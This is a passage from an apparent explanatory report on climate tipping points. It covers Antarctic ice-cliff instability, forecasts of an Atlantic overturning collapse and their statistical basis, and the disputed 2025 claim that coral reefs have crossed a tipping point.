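The alarming projections for this century come from a second and more contested mechanism, marine ice-cliff instability. It starts when an ice shelf disappears, which can happen when surface meltwater drains into crevasses and forces them open, as it did on the Larsen B shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula in 2002. The glacier behind the shelf then ends in a bare cliff. About a tenth of the thickness of nearly floating ice stands above the water, so ice more than 800 metres thick has a cliff of roughly 90 metres. Above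 some height, the cliff is too heavy for the ice to support, and its face breaks off. If the bed deepens inland, the break exposes a taller cliff, which also fails.

Nobody has observed a runaway case of this process, so the evidence for it is indirect. The tallest ice cliffs today stand about 100 metres above the water, and a few glaciers that lost their ice shelves, such as Crane in Antarctica and Jakobshavn in Greenland, retreated quickly afterwards.

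DeConto and Pollard (2016), in *Contribution of Antarctica to past and future sea-level rise*, added cliff failure to a model of the whole Antarctic ice sheet because their earlier model underestimated past sea-level rise. For the Last Interglacial, a warm period about 125,000 years ago, the earlier model simulated an Antarctic contribution of only about 1 metre, while geological evidence indicated 3.6 to 7.4 metres. The new model reached that range. Under very high emissions (the RCP8.5 scenario), its average projections for Antarctica's contribution were 64 to 105 centimetres by 2100 and 13.1 to 15.7 metres by 2500, depending on which estimate of ancient sea level they used to select model versions. With strong emission cuts, the averages for 2100 were 2 to 11 centimetres.

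DeConto and Pollard wrote that their rates of ice loss "should not be viewed as actual predictions". A 2016 news release, *Sea-level rise could nearly double over earlier estimates in next 100 years*, was less cautious, quoting DeConto's warning that this "could spell disaster for many low-lying cities". In the same model, ocean-driven retreat without cliff failure took several thousand years to remove the West Antarctic ice sheet, so the rapid loss depended almost entirely on the newer, less tested processes.

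### How the projections came down

Edwards, Brandon and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Antarctic ice loss due to marine ice cliff instability*, re-examined those results with an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the ice-sheet model that let them test far more settings than DeConto and Pollard could. Under very high emissions, the most likely sea-level contribution by 2100 was 45 centimetres when cliff failure was included, with a long tail of higher values. Without cliff failure, the chance of exceeding 43 centimetres was less than 5%. About half of the model versions with cliff failure, and about half of those without it, matched sea levels in the Pliocene (a warm epoch about three million years ago) and the Last Interglacial, as well as the satellite record. Edwards and colleagues concluded that cliff failure was not needed to explain past sea levels, though the same evidence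 could not rule it out.

*The Paris Climate Agreement and future sea level rise from Antarctica* (DeConto, Pollard and colleagues, 2021) presented a revised model, in which the median projected rise by 2100 under very high emissions fell to 34 centimetres. The reduction came partly from better model physics and partly from a new simulation of the atmosphere in which heavy surface melting began about 25 years later. The revision mostly delayed the projected rise by a few decades, and the long-run figures were still very large, at 1 metre by 2125 and 9.6 metres by 2300.

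DeConto and colleagues (2021) also rejected the finding by Edwards and colleagues that cliff failure isn't needed to explain past ice loss. In their model, no version without cliff failure lost enough ice in the Last Interglacial. Part of the disagreement is about how much model error to allow. DeConto and colleagues required results to fall within the estimated range of past ice loss, while Edwards and colleagues widened that range to account for flaws in the model. For the Pliocene, they widened it so much that every version passed.

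The required range, 3.1 to 6.1 metres of sea-level rise from Antarctica, is uncertain too. Two recent studies of the Bahamas, cited by Stokes and colleagues, put the total rise from all sources at only 1 to 4 metres. If they are right, much of the case for ice-cliff collapse disappears. Another study, of northern Europe, implies about 6 metres from Antarctica alone, which would strengthen the case.

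The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave low confidence to projections that include cliff failure. It kept them out of its main range and presented them as a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", in which very high emissions could raise total sea level by almost 2 metres by 2100 and more than 15 metres by 2300. Low confidence is a judgement about the evidence and does not mean the outcome is improbable. For this reason, Kopp and colleagues object that the IPCC also applies "low-likelihood" to outcomes whose probability nobody knows. They would call these outcomes "unknown-likelihood".

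### Testing the cliffs at Thwaites

Later work has made a runaway retreat this century look less likely. In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability*, Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) replaced the simple cliff rule with one derived from detailed simulations of breaking ice. Under the new rule, cliffs stand until they reach 135 metres, then fail at a rate that rises steeply with height. The researchers used this rule in three ice-sheet models and removed all the floating ice in front of Thwaites at once. Over the 100 years they simulated, the glacier's front stayed roughly where it was.

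A glacier's front retreats only if ice breaks off faster than new ice arrives from behind. Losing the shelf made Thwaites flow up to 3 kilometres a year faster, while the cliffs broke back by at most 6 or 7 metres a day, or about 2.5 kilometres a year. The faster flow also stretched the ice, which thinned by 100 metres a year or more near the front, so the cliff sank before it could fail. In a second experiment, the team first forced the grounding line 50 kilometres inland, into a much deeper basin, and then removed the shelf. The front retreated slightly for a couple of years and stopped. The retreat became unstoppable only when cliffs broke 25 times faster than the rule allowed.

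Morlighem and colleagues describe their rule as conservative, and it leaves out some ordinary ways in which icebergs form. A defender of the 2016 projections could also say that a rule with a higher threshold was bound to give less retreat. Sun and Gudmundsson (2026), in *The potential of marine ice cliff instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, met that objection by running the 2016 rule itself. It sets the rate of cliff failure c, in metres a year, from the cliff height h in metres:

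c = 0 for h up to 80; c = 150(h − 80) for h between 80 and 100; c = 3,000 for h of 100 or more

On a fine grid, the fast glaciers again retreated briefly and recovered as their cliffs sank. Grid cells wider than 2 kilometres gave inaccurate results, and the 2016 and 2021 projections used cells about 10 kilometres wide. The rule also made some slow-moving ice fronts retreat, although the real fronts have cliffs taller than 80 metres and are not retreating.

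That is strong evidence against the 2016 version but weaker evidence against the 2021 model, which allows cliffs to fail at up to 13 kilometres a year, about the rate at which Jakobshavn shed ice between 2002 and 2015. Both tests concern the Amundsen Sea in this century or under present conditions, so neither rules out cliff failure in a much warmer Antarctica.

### What "collapse" means to a glaciologist

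The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration's *Antarctica’s Thwaites Glacier and sea-level rise* (2025) summarizes seven years of work by more than 100 scientists. They consider an abrupt acceleration in the next couple of decades less likely than previously feared. The last large piece of ice shelf in front of Thwaites will probably break up within a decade, but they expect no sudden surge because it already does little to restrain the glacier. UM Today's *Cracking the code of Thwaites ice shelf’s disintegration* (2025) describes this shelf as having broken up progressively over two decades.

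The loss is still speeding up. CPOM's *How satellite altimetry is improving projections of Antarctic ice loss* (2026) reports a projection by Dan Goldberg and colleagues that Thwaites could be losing 180 to 200 billion tonnes of ice a year by 2067, nearly as much as all of Antarctica loses now. That would raise sea level by about half a millimetre a year. Thwaites holds enough ice to raise it by 65 centimetres, so at that rate the glacier would last another 1,200 years, though nobody expects the rate to stay constant.

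Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) put the threshold for losing the West Antarctic ice sheet at 1.5 °C and estimate that the loss would take about 2,000 years, or 500 at the fastest. News reports usually give the temperature and leave out the time. If the ice sheet's full 5.3 metres of sea-level rise were spread over 2,000 years, the average would be 2.7 millimetres a year, less than the current rise of 4.5 millimetres a year from all causes. Over 500 years it would be nearly 11 millimetres a year. The IPCC considers rates of 10 to 20 millimetres a year very hard to adapt to, because coastal defences take so long to plan and build.

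The word "collapse" obscures the difference between irreversible and sudden loss. In ordinary speech, it suggests a building coming down. Glaciologists use it to mean that the retreat sustains itself and that the ice will not come back on any useful timescale, since an ice sheet needs tens of thousands of years to regrow. Stokes and colleagues can therefore write of a "millennial-scale collapse" without contradiction.

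Kopp and colleagues argue that a rise of several metres has far less dramatic consequences over many centuries than over one or two, because people can adapt. If the sea rises steadily by 3 metres over 200 years, a sea wall built to last a century must cope with an extra 1.5 metres, compared with 15 centimetres if the same rise takes 2,000 years.

The loss could still be faster than the slow end of the range. About 14,700 years ago, melting ice sheets raised the sea by 3.5 to 4 metres in a century, although there were more ice sheets then. Ridges on the seabed show that Thwaites once retreated at more than 2 kilometres a year, twice its present pace. The Thwaites researchers have also found that tides pump warm seawater up to 10 kilometres beneath the glacier and melt it, but they have not yet quantified the full effect. They do not rule out a general collapse of the West Antarctic sheet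 by the end of the 22nd century, which would be faster than even the 500-year estimate.

### Committed already?

Stokes and colleagues, including DeConto, think we may already have passed the threshold. They argue that present warming, which they put at 1.2 °C, would probably raise sea level by several metres over the coming centuries even if it went no higher. They cite studies in which holding today's conditions constant eventually makes West Antarctica's retreat irreversible and raises sea level by 2.7 to 3.5 metres over millennia. In another model, the ice sheet did not regrow to its present size until the world was 1 °C cooler than before industrialisation.

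The geological evidence supports the same conclusion but is harder to use. During the Last Interglacial, the world was only about 1 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times, and sea level was between 2 and 9 metres higher than now. But Antarctica was perhaps 4 to 5 °C warmer, so the period was less like the present than the global figure suggests.

The evidence that the ice sheet is committed to long-term loss is stronger than the evidence for how fast that loss will happen. When DeConto and colleagues held the climate at 2020 conditions in a model that included cliff failure, Antarctica added 5 centimetres to sea level by 2100, 20 by 2200, 75 by 2300 and 134 by 2500. In a different model, the rise did not reach about a metre until the year 3000. Someone waiting for obvious signs of the loss would see very little in the first century.

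Whether the ice loss is committed also depends on the warming lasting. One analysis that Stokes and colleagues cite found that the present retreat is not yet irreversible, so cooling might still stop it. Ritchie and colleagues think that slow systems such as ice sheets may tolerate a short overshoot of their thresholds.

A slow loss can still justify early action, because emissions in the next few decades will largely determine how much ice goes and how quickly, long before most of the water arrives. Stokes and colleagues cite an estimate that every five-year delay in peak carbon dioxide emissions adds about 20 centimetres to sea level in 2300. Around 230 million people live within a metre of today's sea level. Losing the ice might also help to tip other parts of the climate system. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration considers faster loss from the region unavoidable, but its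 models suggest that emission cuts in line with the Paris Agreement could delay the greatest acceleration until after 2100. That would give coastal cities several more decades to build defences or move.

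## The Atlantic overturning circulation: a date for collapse, and whether a single threshold exists

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) could collapse much faster than an ice sheet. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a collapse would take about 50 years. The circulation moves about 17 million cubic metres of water a second, or 17 sverdrups (Sv), north past the latitude of Florida. The heat this water releases helps keep northern Europe mild. In 2023 a forecast that the AMOC would most likely collapse around 2057 made headlines in many countries. The forecast assumes that the AMOC has a threshold and is approaching it at a steady pace. Researchers have since questioned both the date and the threshold.

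### How salt could give the circulation two states

Seawater sinks in the far North Atlantic because it is cold and salty, which makes it dense. The circulation brings much of that salt from warmer latitudes, where evaporation leaves it behind. If the circulation slows, less salt arrives, while rain, rivers and melting ice keep diluting the surface. The water becomes lighter and sinks less, which slows the circulation further. Oceanographers call this the salt-advection feedback.

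In 1961 the oceanographer Henry Stommel used a model of two connected boxes of water to show that this feedback can produce two stable states. In a simplified version, the flow q between a warm southern box and a cold northern one is

q = 1 − s

where 1 stands for the temperature difference that drives the flow and s for the salt difference that opposes it. Fresh water enters the northern box at a rate f, and the flow removes it at a rate of q times s. The two rates balance when

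f = q(1 − q)

With no fresh water, q is 1, and it falls to 0.8 when f is 0.16. The right-hand side peaks at 0.25, when q is 0.5. If f rises above that peak, no steady flow in the original direction can remove the fresh water fast enough, and the circulation drops from half strength to a weak flow the other way. The reversed flow is also stable for every f between 0 and 0.25, so reducing f to 0.2 would not restore the original circulation.

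For decades researchers found tipping of the Atlantic overturning circulation mainly in simple models. Then van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023), in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, produced a tipping event in the Community Earth System Model (CESM), a full-scale climate model, by adding fresh water to the North Atlantic. *Asymmetry of AMOC Hysteresis in a State-of-the-Art Global Climate Model* (2023) describes a 4,400-year simulation with the same model in which the circulation collapsed and then recovered. The collapse and recovery happened at freshwater inputs about 0.4 Sv apart, so the model has two possible states over a wide range of inputs. For comparison, Greenland's current net ice loss supplies less than 0.01 Sv. The experiment is good evidence about the mechanism, but it isn't a forecast.

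*Destabilization of Earth system tipping elements* (Boers, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites records of past climates in which the real AMOC appears to have switched fairly abruptly between its strong mode and a much weaker one. The best-known cases come from the last ice age, when the North Atlantic was very different from today's.

### Warning signs in the fluctuations

In principle, critical slowing down is measurable in a system's fluctuations before anything collapses. Near a stable state, the displacement x follows

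dx = −λx dt + σ dW

where λ is the recovery rate and σ dW stands for random pushes, such as those from the weather. The pushes add σ² per unit of time to the average of x², and recovery removes 2λ times that average. These balance when the variance is

σ²/2λ

The autocorrelation, which measures how closely x resembles its own value a time Δt earlier, is

exp(−λΔt)

At a fold λ reaches zero, so both quantities rise on the way there.

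Suppose σ is 1 and the recovery rate λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per year. The variance rises from 1 to 5, and the autocorrelation from one year to the next rises from 0.61 to 0.90. These changes are large but hard to estimate from a short record. The relative error of a variance estimated from T years of data is roughly √(2/λT). For a 50-year record, that is 28% at the higher recovery rate and 63% at the lower one, where each fluctuation lasts about ten years and so the record contains only a handful.

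The pushes can also change. If their size, σ, grows by 41%, the variance doubles even though the system is as stable as before. The autocorrelation would stay the same, so researchers check both. But if the pushes become more persistent, both indicators can rise without any loss of stability.

### The year 2057

Instruments have monitored the AMOC continuously only since 2004. To get a longer record, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in the subpolar gyre, a rotating system of currents south of Greenland. Climate models suggest that temperatures there track the circulation's strength. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted twice the average warming of the world's sea surface from the gyre temperatures, to allow for faster warming at high latitudes. In 50-year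 windows centred on about 1970 and later, variance and autocorrelation both rose above the range expected from a stable system.

Predicting a date required two more assumptions, that the AMOC is approaching a fold and that its forcing has been moving towards the critical value at a constant rate. Near a fold, the recovery rate λ is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to that value, so λ² falls linearly with time, and the predicted collapse date is when it reaches zero.

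A made-up case shows how sensitive the predicted date is to the estimate of λ. If λ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 per year over 90 years, λ² has fallen three-quarters of the way to zero, and at that rate the threshold is 30 years off. If λ has only fallen to 0.35, the threshold is about 86 years off. With σ at 1, a 50-year record would give a variance of 2.0 ± 0.8 in the first case and 1.4 ± 0.5 in the second, too close to tell them apart. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also fitted their equation to the whole record at once, which uses the data more efficiently but makes the result depend more on the equation being right.

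Their central estimate for the collapse was 2057. The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 2034 to 2128, while the published interval, as quoted in *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024), was 2025 to 2095. Both intervals cover only the random error if the assumptions hold. They don't account for the chance that the AMOC has no fold, that the forcing will not change linearly, or that surface temperatures are a poor guide to the circulation.

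*Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* also estimates a date, using salinity near the southern edge of the Atlantic, the best predictor in CESM. It puts the collapse between 2037 and 2064, with a mean of 2050. The agreement with 2057 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies estimate when a collapse will happen and neither date allows for the possibility that it won't.

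Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues tested how much the date depended on such choices. They repeated the calculation with other datasets and methods and got dates from 2050 to 8065, according to ScienceBlog's *Not the day after tomorrow*. This kind of extrapolation easily produces dates thousands of years away, because a line that slopes down only slightly takes a very long time to reach zero. The results show that the historical data cannot fix a date, and they don't rule out a collapse of the AMOC before 2050.

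Better data would help only up to a point. With Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's fitted values, a 50-year window is long enough to detect rising variance only in about the last 47 years before the threshold. In the last 16 years or so, random fluctuations would probably tip the system before another window of data had accumulated.

### Signals with no tipping point

A rise in these indicators may not mean that a tipping point exists. In *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) ran a simple AMOC model twice with slowly increasing fresh water. The circulation reached a tipping point in the run with a strong salt-advection feedback, but declined smoothly and reversibly in the run with a weak one. Variance, autocorrelation and a third, more robust indicator rose significantly in both. A system can recover more slowly as conditions change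 without losing its stable state.

Measurement practices can also make variance appear to rise. One widely used ocean dataset fills gaps with the average for 1971 to 2000, so decades with few measurements look less variable than they were, and variance seems to grow as coverage improves. A single event can have the same effect. In a climate simulation of the 150 years around the 1257 eruption of Samalas in Indonesia, Rietkerk and colleagues found an apparently significant rise in variance over 24% of the Earth's surface.

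They compare the usual reasoning to hearing a car alarm and assuming a burglary. Burglaries nearly always set off alarms, but most alarms have some other cause, such as a passing truck. Their remedy is Bayes' rule:

odds of an approaching tipping point, given the signal = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if a tipping point is approaching, divided by its probability if none is. In a worked example, they suppose that experts think it twice as likely that no tipping point is approaching, which gives prior odds of 0.5, or a probability of 33%. Their simple model produces a modest upward trend in an indicator about five times as often without a tipping point as with one, a likelihood ratio of 0.191. Observing that trend changes the odds to 0.191 × 0.5 = 0.0955 and lowers the probability to 0.0955/1.0955, or 8.7%, even though the trend would count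 as a significant warning under standard tests. A ratio of 5 would have raised the probability to 71%. The figures are invented and are not evidence about the real AMOC.

Boers and colleagues, who include Ben-Yami, accept that false alarms are a serious problem and that the data cannot yield a reliable date, but they think the AMOC signals should be taken seriously. They argue that false alarms are less common if researchers apply the method only where there are independent reasons to expect a tipping point, as there are for the AMOC, which has a known feedback and a history of abrupt change. Similar signals preceded some abrupt shifts during the last ice age. For the modern AMOC, they appear in several temperature and salinity records, even after researchers allow for persistent noise and changing data coverage. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC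 tipping point* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) goes further, concluding from observations and models together that a threshold is approaching.

Much of this dispute is about the prior odds of tipping. Rietkerk and colleagues would set them fairly low, because the AMOC often tips in simple models but rarely in complex ones. Boers and colleagues suspect that the complex models are too stable, since many cannot reproduce past abrupt changes. Their argument is a good reason to believe that the AMOC can tip but a weaker reason to believe that it will tip soon, because a circulation with a threshold at 8 °C of warming would have the same feedback and history as one with a threshold at 2 °C. The rest of the case has to come from the signals, and judging their strength requires an estimate of how often they would appear even if the AMOC were not close to tipping.

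The speed of climate change makes that harder. The theory assumes that the forcing changes slowly compared with the system, so the system stays near its stable state. The ratio of the system's timescale to the forcing's should therefore be far below 1, but Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, estimate it at 0.3 to 6 for the AMOC. Christiansen and Yang (2026), in *On the robustness of Early Warning Indicators*, tested the indicators on climate models with known tipping points. In some cases, the indicators changed significantly only after the system had tipped.

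### What climate models do

The other way to assess the risk is to apply strong forcing to a climate model and see whether the circulation stops. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Jonathan Baker and colleagues examined simulations from 34 models with either four times the pre-industrial carbon dioxide or very large inputs of fresh water. The AMOC weakened, often severely, but did not stop. Winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, and water had to sink somewhere to replace it. In most models some began to sink in the Pacific, but not enough to balance the upwelling without the Atlantic.

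Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues reached a more worrying result the same year by extending simulations to 2300, when most projections stop at 2100. Under the highest emissions, every model lost its deep overturning, and at least one model lost it in each of the other scenarios, including those with low emissions (summarised in Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, 2026, *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*).

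The shutdowns followed a common sequence. In late winter, surface water in the subpolar Atlantic normally mixes down to about 1,000 metres. As the air above warmed, the surface lost less heat and stayed lighter, and within 20 to 30 years the mixing reached less than 200 metres. That cut off the dense water that feeds the deep western Atlantic and drives the southward return flow. The existing dense water took about 50 more years to drain away, and the deep circulation weakened as it did. As less salt came north, the salt-advection feedback made the surface lighter still. Warming was the main trigger. The change in heat loss over the mixing regions mattered at least ten times as much as the change in fresh water, even counting meltwater from Greenland. Experiments that add fresh water to a model therefore test the feedback but not the most likely cause.

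The disagreement with Baker and colleagues is partly about what counts as a collapse. A shallow circulation survives in the shutdown runs, but it no longer carries heat to the subpolar Atlantic. According to Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks, the effect on Europe's climate is the same as if the AMOC had vanished. Either side could therefore cite a model in which a few sverdrups of flow remain.

Climate scientists long suspected that their models made the AMOC too stable, but Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks ask whether the latest models make it too unstable. Measurements from 2005 to 2023 show no significant decline in the circulation. Some of the models also warm too much in response to carbon dioxide and react too strongly to cleaner air, and most are too coarse to represent ocean eddies, which might help sustain the mixing. The two researchers do not claim that the models are probably too unstable,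 and nobody has completed most of the checks they list for settling the question.

Other recent results also differ. Live Science's *Greenland meltwater will drive a 'strong weakening, but not a shutdown'* describes a study in which meltwater reduced the AMOC's strength by an extra 10 to 20% by 2100. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) concludes that, at the rate of warming now projected, a collapse could begin at about 2.5 °C, which the world might reach around 2060. This is well below Armstrong McKay and colleagues' central estimate of 4 °C because the circulation may fail to adjust to fast warming that it would survive at a slower rate. The 2060 date is close to the 2057 forecast only by coincidence. It is when a collapse might start under one warming path, and the collapse could then take a century.

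### Ten runs with the same forcing

The results so far do not establish where the threshold lies, and an experiment at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies (GISS) raised the possibility that looking for one is a mistake. Romanou, Rind and colleagues (2022), in *AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G*, ran the institute's climate model ten times under SSP2-4.5, a scenario with intermediate emissions. All ten runs had the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences, with no added fresh water. Only the starting conditions differed, so each run had its own sequence of weather.

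The AMOC weakened at first. After 400 years it was strong again in eight runs and had collapsed in two. Romanou and colleagues attribute the split to chance differences in how much sea ice drifted into the Irminger Sea, east of Greenland's southern tip, and melted there. Melting ice freshens the surface water and hinders sinking. The runs diverged after greenhouse gas growth slowed towards the end of the 21st century, when the circulation was already weak and a fairly small disturbance could decide the outcome. Orbe, Rind and colleagues report in *Atmospheric Response to a Collapse of the North Atlantic Circulation* that the eight recoveries came at different times and that the jet stream over the Atlantic grew stronger in the collapsed runs.

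With two collapses in only ten runs, the model's true collapse rate under this scenario could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%, so the runs do not establish a 20% risk. Other models would have their own rates.

Kopp and colleagues argue that this experiment undermines the idea of an AMOC tipping point. They distinguish an unknown threshold from a chance outcome. If the AMOC collapses at exactly 3 °C, but scientists know only that the threshold lies between 1.4 and 8 °C, two identical Earths warmed to 2.5 °C would both keep their circulation, and better science could eventually explain why. If the circulation can collapse on one Earth but survive on the other, some uncertainty will remain however much scientists learn. Because identical forcing gave different outcomes in the GISS model, they conclude that its AMOC has no critical threshold definable in terms of forcing.

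### Does the split rule out a threshold?

The split in outcomes under the same forcing shows that forcing alone doesn't determine the result, but it doesn't show that there is no critical level. Noise can tip the fold model from the first section before F reaches its critical value, so two copies held at the same F can end up in different states even though the threshold exists.

*Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation* (Börner, Mehling and colleagues, 2025) found the same combination in a simplified climate model with a moving ocean, atmosphere and sea ice. With carbon dioxide at 360 parts per million (ppm), the level in 1995, a strong and a weak circulation were both stable for 4,000 years, but at 460 ppm only the weak one was. The strong state therefore disappears at some concentration in between, which is a threshold in forcing.

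The threshold was almost useless for predicting what any single run would do. Eleven runs at a constant 460 ppm began from nearly identical conditions. Some collapsed after 400 to 500 years, others took more than 6,000, and two had not collapsed when the simulation stopped at 7,000. The strong state was no longer stable, but the circulation could stay near it for thousands of years and sometimes seemed to recover before collapsing. Under realistic emission scenarios, the circulation survived with low emissions and collapsed in every run with high emissions. Under SSP2-4.5, some runs collapsed and others did not, as in the NASA runs.

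Börner and colleagues describe their model as simplified, and they do not know whether the real AMOC has such a threshold. Even so, their result shows that Kopp and colleagues inferred too much. The practical point Kopp and colleagues make still holds, because a critical concentration that leaves the outcome open for centuries or millennia is not the sharp line that "tipping point" suggests to most people.

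Börner and colleagues examined three of the NASA runs and note that even the one whose circulation was still weak in 2500 eventually recovered. That run may have been in a very long temporary state rather than a second stable one. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) raises the same doubt about simulated AMOC collapses in general. The difference would hardly matter to people living through several centuries of weak circulation, but it does matter for whether the change can be called irreversible.

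A stronger argument against a single threshold is that, in runs of the climate model CESM, the emissions level at which the AMOC tipped depended on how much fresh water was added. Börner and Dijkstra applied their tipping test, which checks whether a model with a purely proportional response can explain the record, to several of these runs. In one set, with a constant extra 0.18 Sv of fresh water, the AMOC weakened and recovered under intermediate emissions. A proportional model fitted to that run underestimated the weakening under very high emissions by more than 5 Sv, so only the very high emissions run counted as tipping. With 0.45 Sv, the AMOC tipped under intermediate emissions too.

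The speed of the carbon dioxide increase also mattered. Starting from the same state with 0.45 Sv, the AMOC tipped when carbon dioxide rose by 2.5 ppm a year, about today's rate, but not at 0.5 ppm a year. A slow enough increase can even strengthen it. The simulations show this dependence on fresh water and speed directly, so it does not rest on the test's disputed choice of null model. Any critical carbon dioxide concentration for CESM would have to be stated with a freshwater input and a rate of increase, but the published range of 1.4 to 8 °C for the real AMOC is given without either.

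### How large the risk is

The data cannot show that the AMOC will collapse around 2057, and a narrow interval around that year implied more precision than the data support. They also do not rule out a collapse this century. In its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC had only medium confidence that the AMOC will not collapse abruptly before 2100. In the simulations that Drijfhout and colleagues extended, deep mixing failed decades before the circulation did, so people could trigger a shutdown this century that becomes obvious only in the next.

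A collapse would have severe consequences. In the model used by Börner and colleagues, losing the strong circulation cooled parts of the northern hemisphere by more than 10 °C, dried northern Europe and moved the tropical rain belt south. Global warming would offset some of the cooling but would not restore the earlier rainfall patterns. Rietkerk and colleagues point out that risk is probability multiplied by consequence, so even a fairly low probability of collapse could justify raising the alarm. Boers, quoted by ScienceBlog, thinks the uncertainty is a reason for more caution than a precise date would be.

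If chance matters as much as the NASA runs suggest, there may be no level of warming just below which the AMOC is safe. Higher emissions would still make a collapse more likely. In the simplified model, the circulation survived under low emissions and collapsed in every run under high ones. In the extended simulations, shutdowns were most common under the highest emissions.

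## Coral reefs: the first tipping point declared crossed

The forecast AMOC collapse may be decades away, but scientists have announced that coral reefs are already tipping. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, released by the University of Exeter and its partners on 13 October 2025, declared that the world had reached its first Earth system tipping point, with warm-water reefs dying on a wide scale. More than 160 scientists contributed to the report. The reef scientists who object mostly agree that reefs are in serious decline, but they doubt that a single global temperature can describe it.

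### The announcement and the headlines

Reef-building corals depend on algae that live in their tissues and feed them by photosynthesis. When the water stays too warm, corals expel the algae and turn white, a process called bleaching. A bleached coral is still alive and can recover if the water cools soon enough.

The report put the threshold for reefs at 1.2 °C of global warming (range 1 to 1.5 °C) and current warming at about 1.4 °C. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* said reefs would be virtually certain to tip (above 99% probability) even if warming stabilised at 1.5 °C. The University of Exeter added that the world would lose reefs "on any meaningful scale" unless warming fell back towards 1 °C, though small refuges might survive and conservation could preserve fragments.

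The report cites as evidence a bleaching event that began in January 2023 and is the largest on record. Heat strong enough to cause bleaching had reached 84.4% of the world's reefs, according to Gizmodo's *New Report Finds One of Earth's Most Precious Ecosystems Has Already Crossed* (2025), and scientists had documented mass bleaching in at least 83 countries and territories. The 84.4% measures exposure to heat, not how much coral bleached or died. Some news reports blurred this distinction, including an AFP story, Al-Monitor's *World's coral reefs crossing survival limit* (2025), which said the bleaching itself had spread to more than 80% of reefs.

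Many headlines sounded more final than the announcement, including 404 Media's *Earth's Climate Has Passed Its First Irreversible Tipping Point* and Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025). ScienceAlert's *Mass coral die-offs confirm first breach of a major climate tipping point* opened with the statement that Earth's temperatures can no longer sustain warm-water reefs. None of the three articles mentioned refuges in its opening.

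The scientists share some of the responsibility. The University of Exeter's announcement used "has been reached" in its first sentence and "are passing" further down, and Tim Lenton, who led the report, told TIME that "we've crossed a tipping point in the climate system". Warming has passed the central estimate and many reefs are dying, but that doesn't mean their loss is certain. The report recommends cooling the planet back towards 1 °C, on the assumption that the loss can still be avoided.

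### Where 1.2 °C comes from

Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the reef threshold at 1.5 °C in 2022, with a range of 1 to 2 °C. The 2023 *Global Tipping Points* report lowered it to 1.2 °C, and Pearce-Kelly, Altieri and colleagues endorsed the new figure in *Considerations for determining warm-water coral reef tipping points* (2025). They drew on IPCC assessments, which dated large-scale bleaching to the 1990s, at around 0.7 °C of warming, and judged the risk to reefs very high at 1.2 °C. They also argued that most assessments leave out how heat combines with other pressures, such as acidification, disease and pollution, and they recommended favouring lower thresholds as a precaution where knowledge is lacking.

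Precaution is a good reason to set a low target for warming, but a cautious estimate of the threshold is a poor basis for announcing that reefs have crossed it. Such an estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, so warming will probably reach it before the actual threshold. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues also define reef collapse quite strictly. Living coral cover must fall too low to support the reef's usual life, typically to about 10% of its surface, and then fail to recover for a decade, so a reef that died in 2024 could not meet the definition before 2034.

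One referee asked which changes were irreversible, over what timescale and with what confidence intervals, and called the paper's use of the literature selective and out of date. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues replied in their *Author response to reviewer comments* that they had used published values and the IPCC's definition, and they added newer references. The journal published the article as a perspective piece.

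One review the referee recommended also questions the older 1.5 °C threshold. Klein, Roch and Duarte (2024), in *Systematic review of the uncertainty of coral reef futures under climate change*, examined 79 studies that project the future of reefs. About a third used "excess heat" models, but these studies received 68% of the citations, and the 2022 threshold rests on several of them. The models add up the heat above each place's normal summer maximum, so 1 °C of excess for eight weeks counts as 8 "degree heating weeks", and they assume severe bleaching above a fixed total. If a patch of ocean exceeds that total too often, such as twice a decade, the models count its reefs as degraded. They rarely simulate biology, such as corals growing back or adapting. Klein and colleagues conclude that excess-heat studies may project worse outcomes than the others, although the review could compare only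 a fraction of the 79.

The "above 99%" figure also depends on the chosen range, because it follows from treating 1.5 °C as the upper limit. If 1.5 °C were instead the 95th percentile, as Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox assumed in their overshoot study, the probability would be 95%. Neither figure accounts for the chance that the range itself is wrong.

### Reefs that differ, and the authors' reply

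Tim McClanahan, who directs marine science at the Wildlife Conservation Society, thinks that models based on a few temperature variables are too coarse. The society's *Rising Temperatures Threaten Reefs* (2024) describes a study that applied machine learning to data from 1,000 field studies in the western Indian Ocean and found pockets of reef that may withstand warming better than scientists had feared. In the society's *AI Models Outperform Traditional Climate Predictions*, McClanahan says that depth, currents, temperature swings and fishing also affect how a reef responds. He expects devastating losses on many reefs and resilience or recovery on some.

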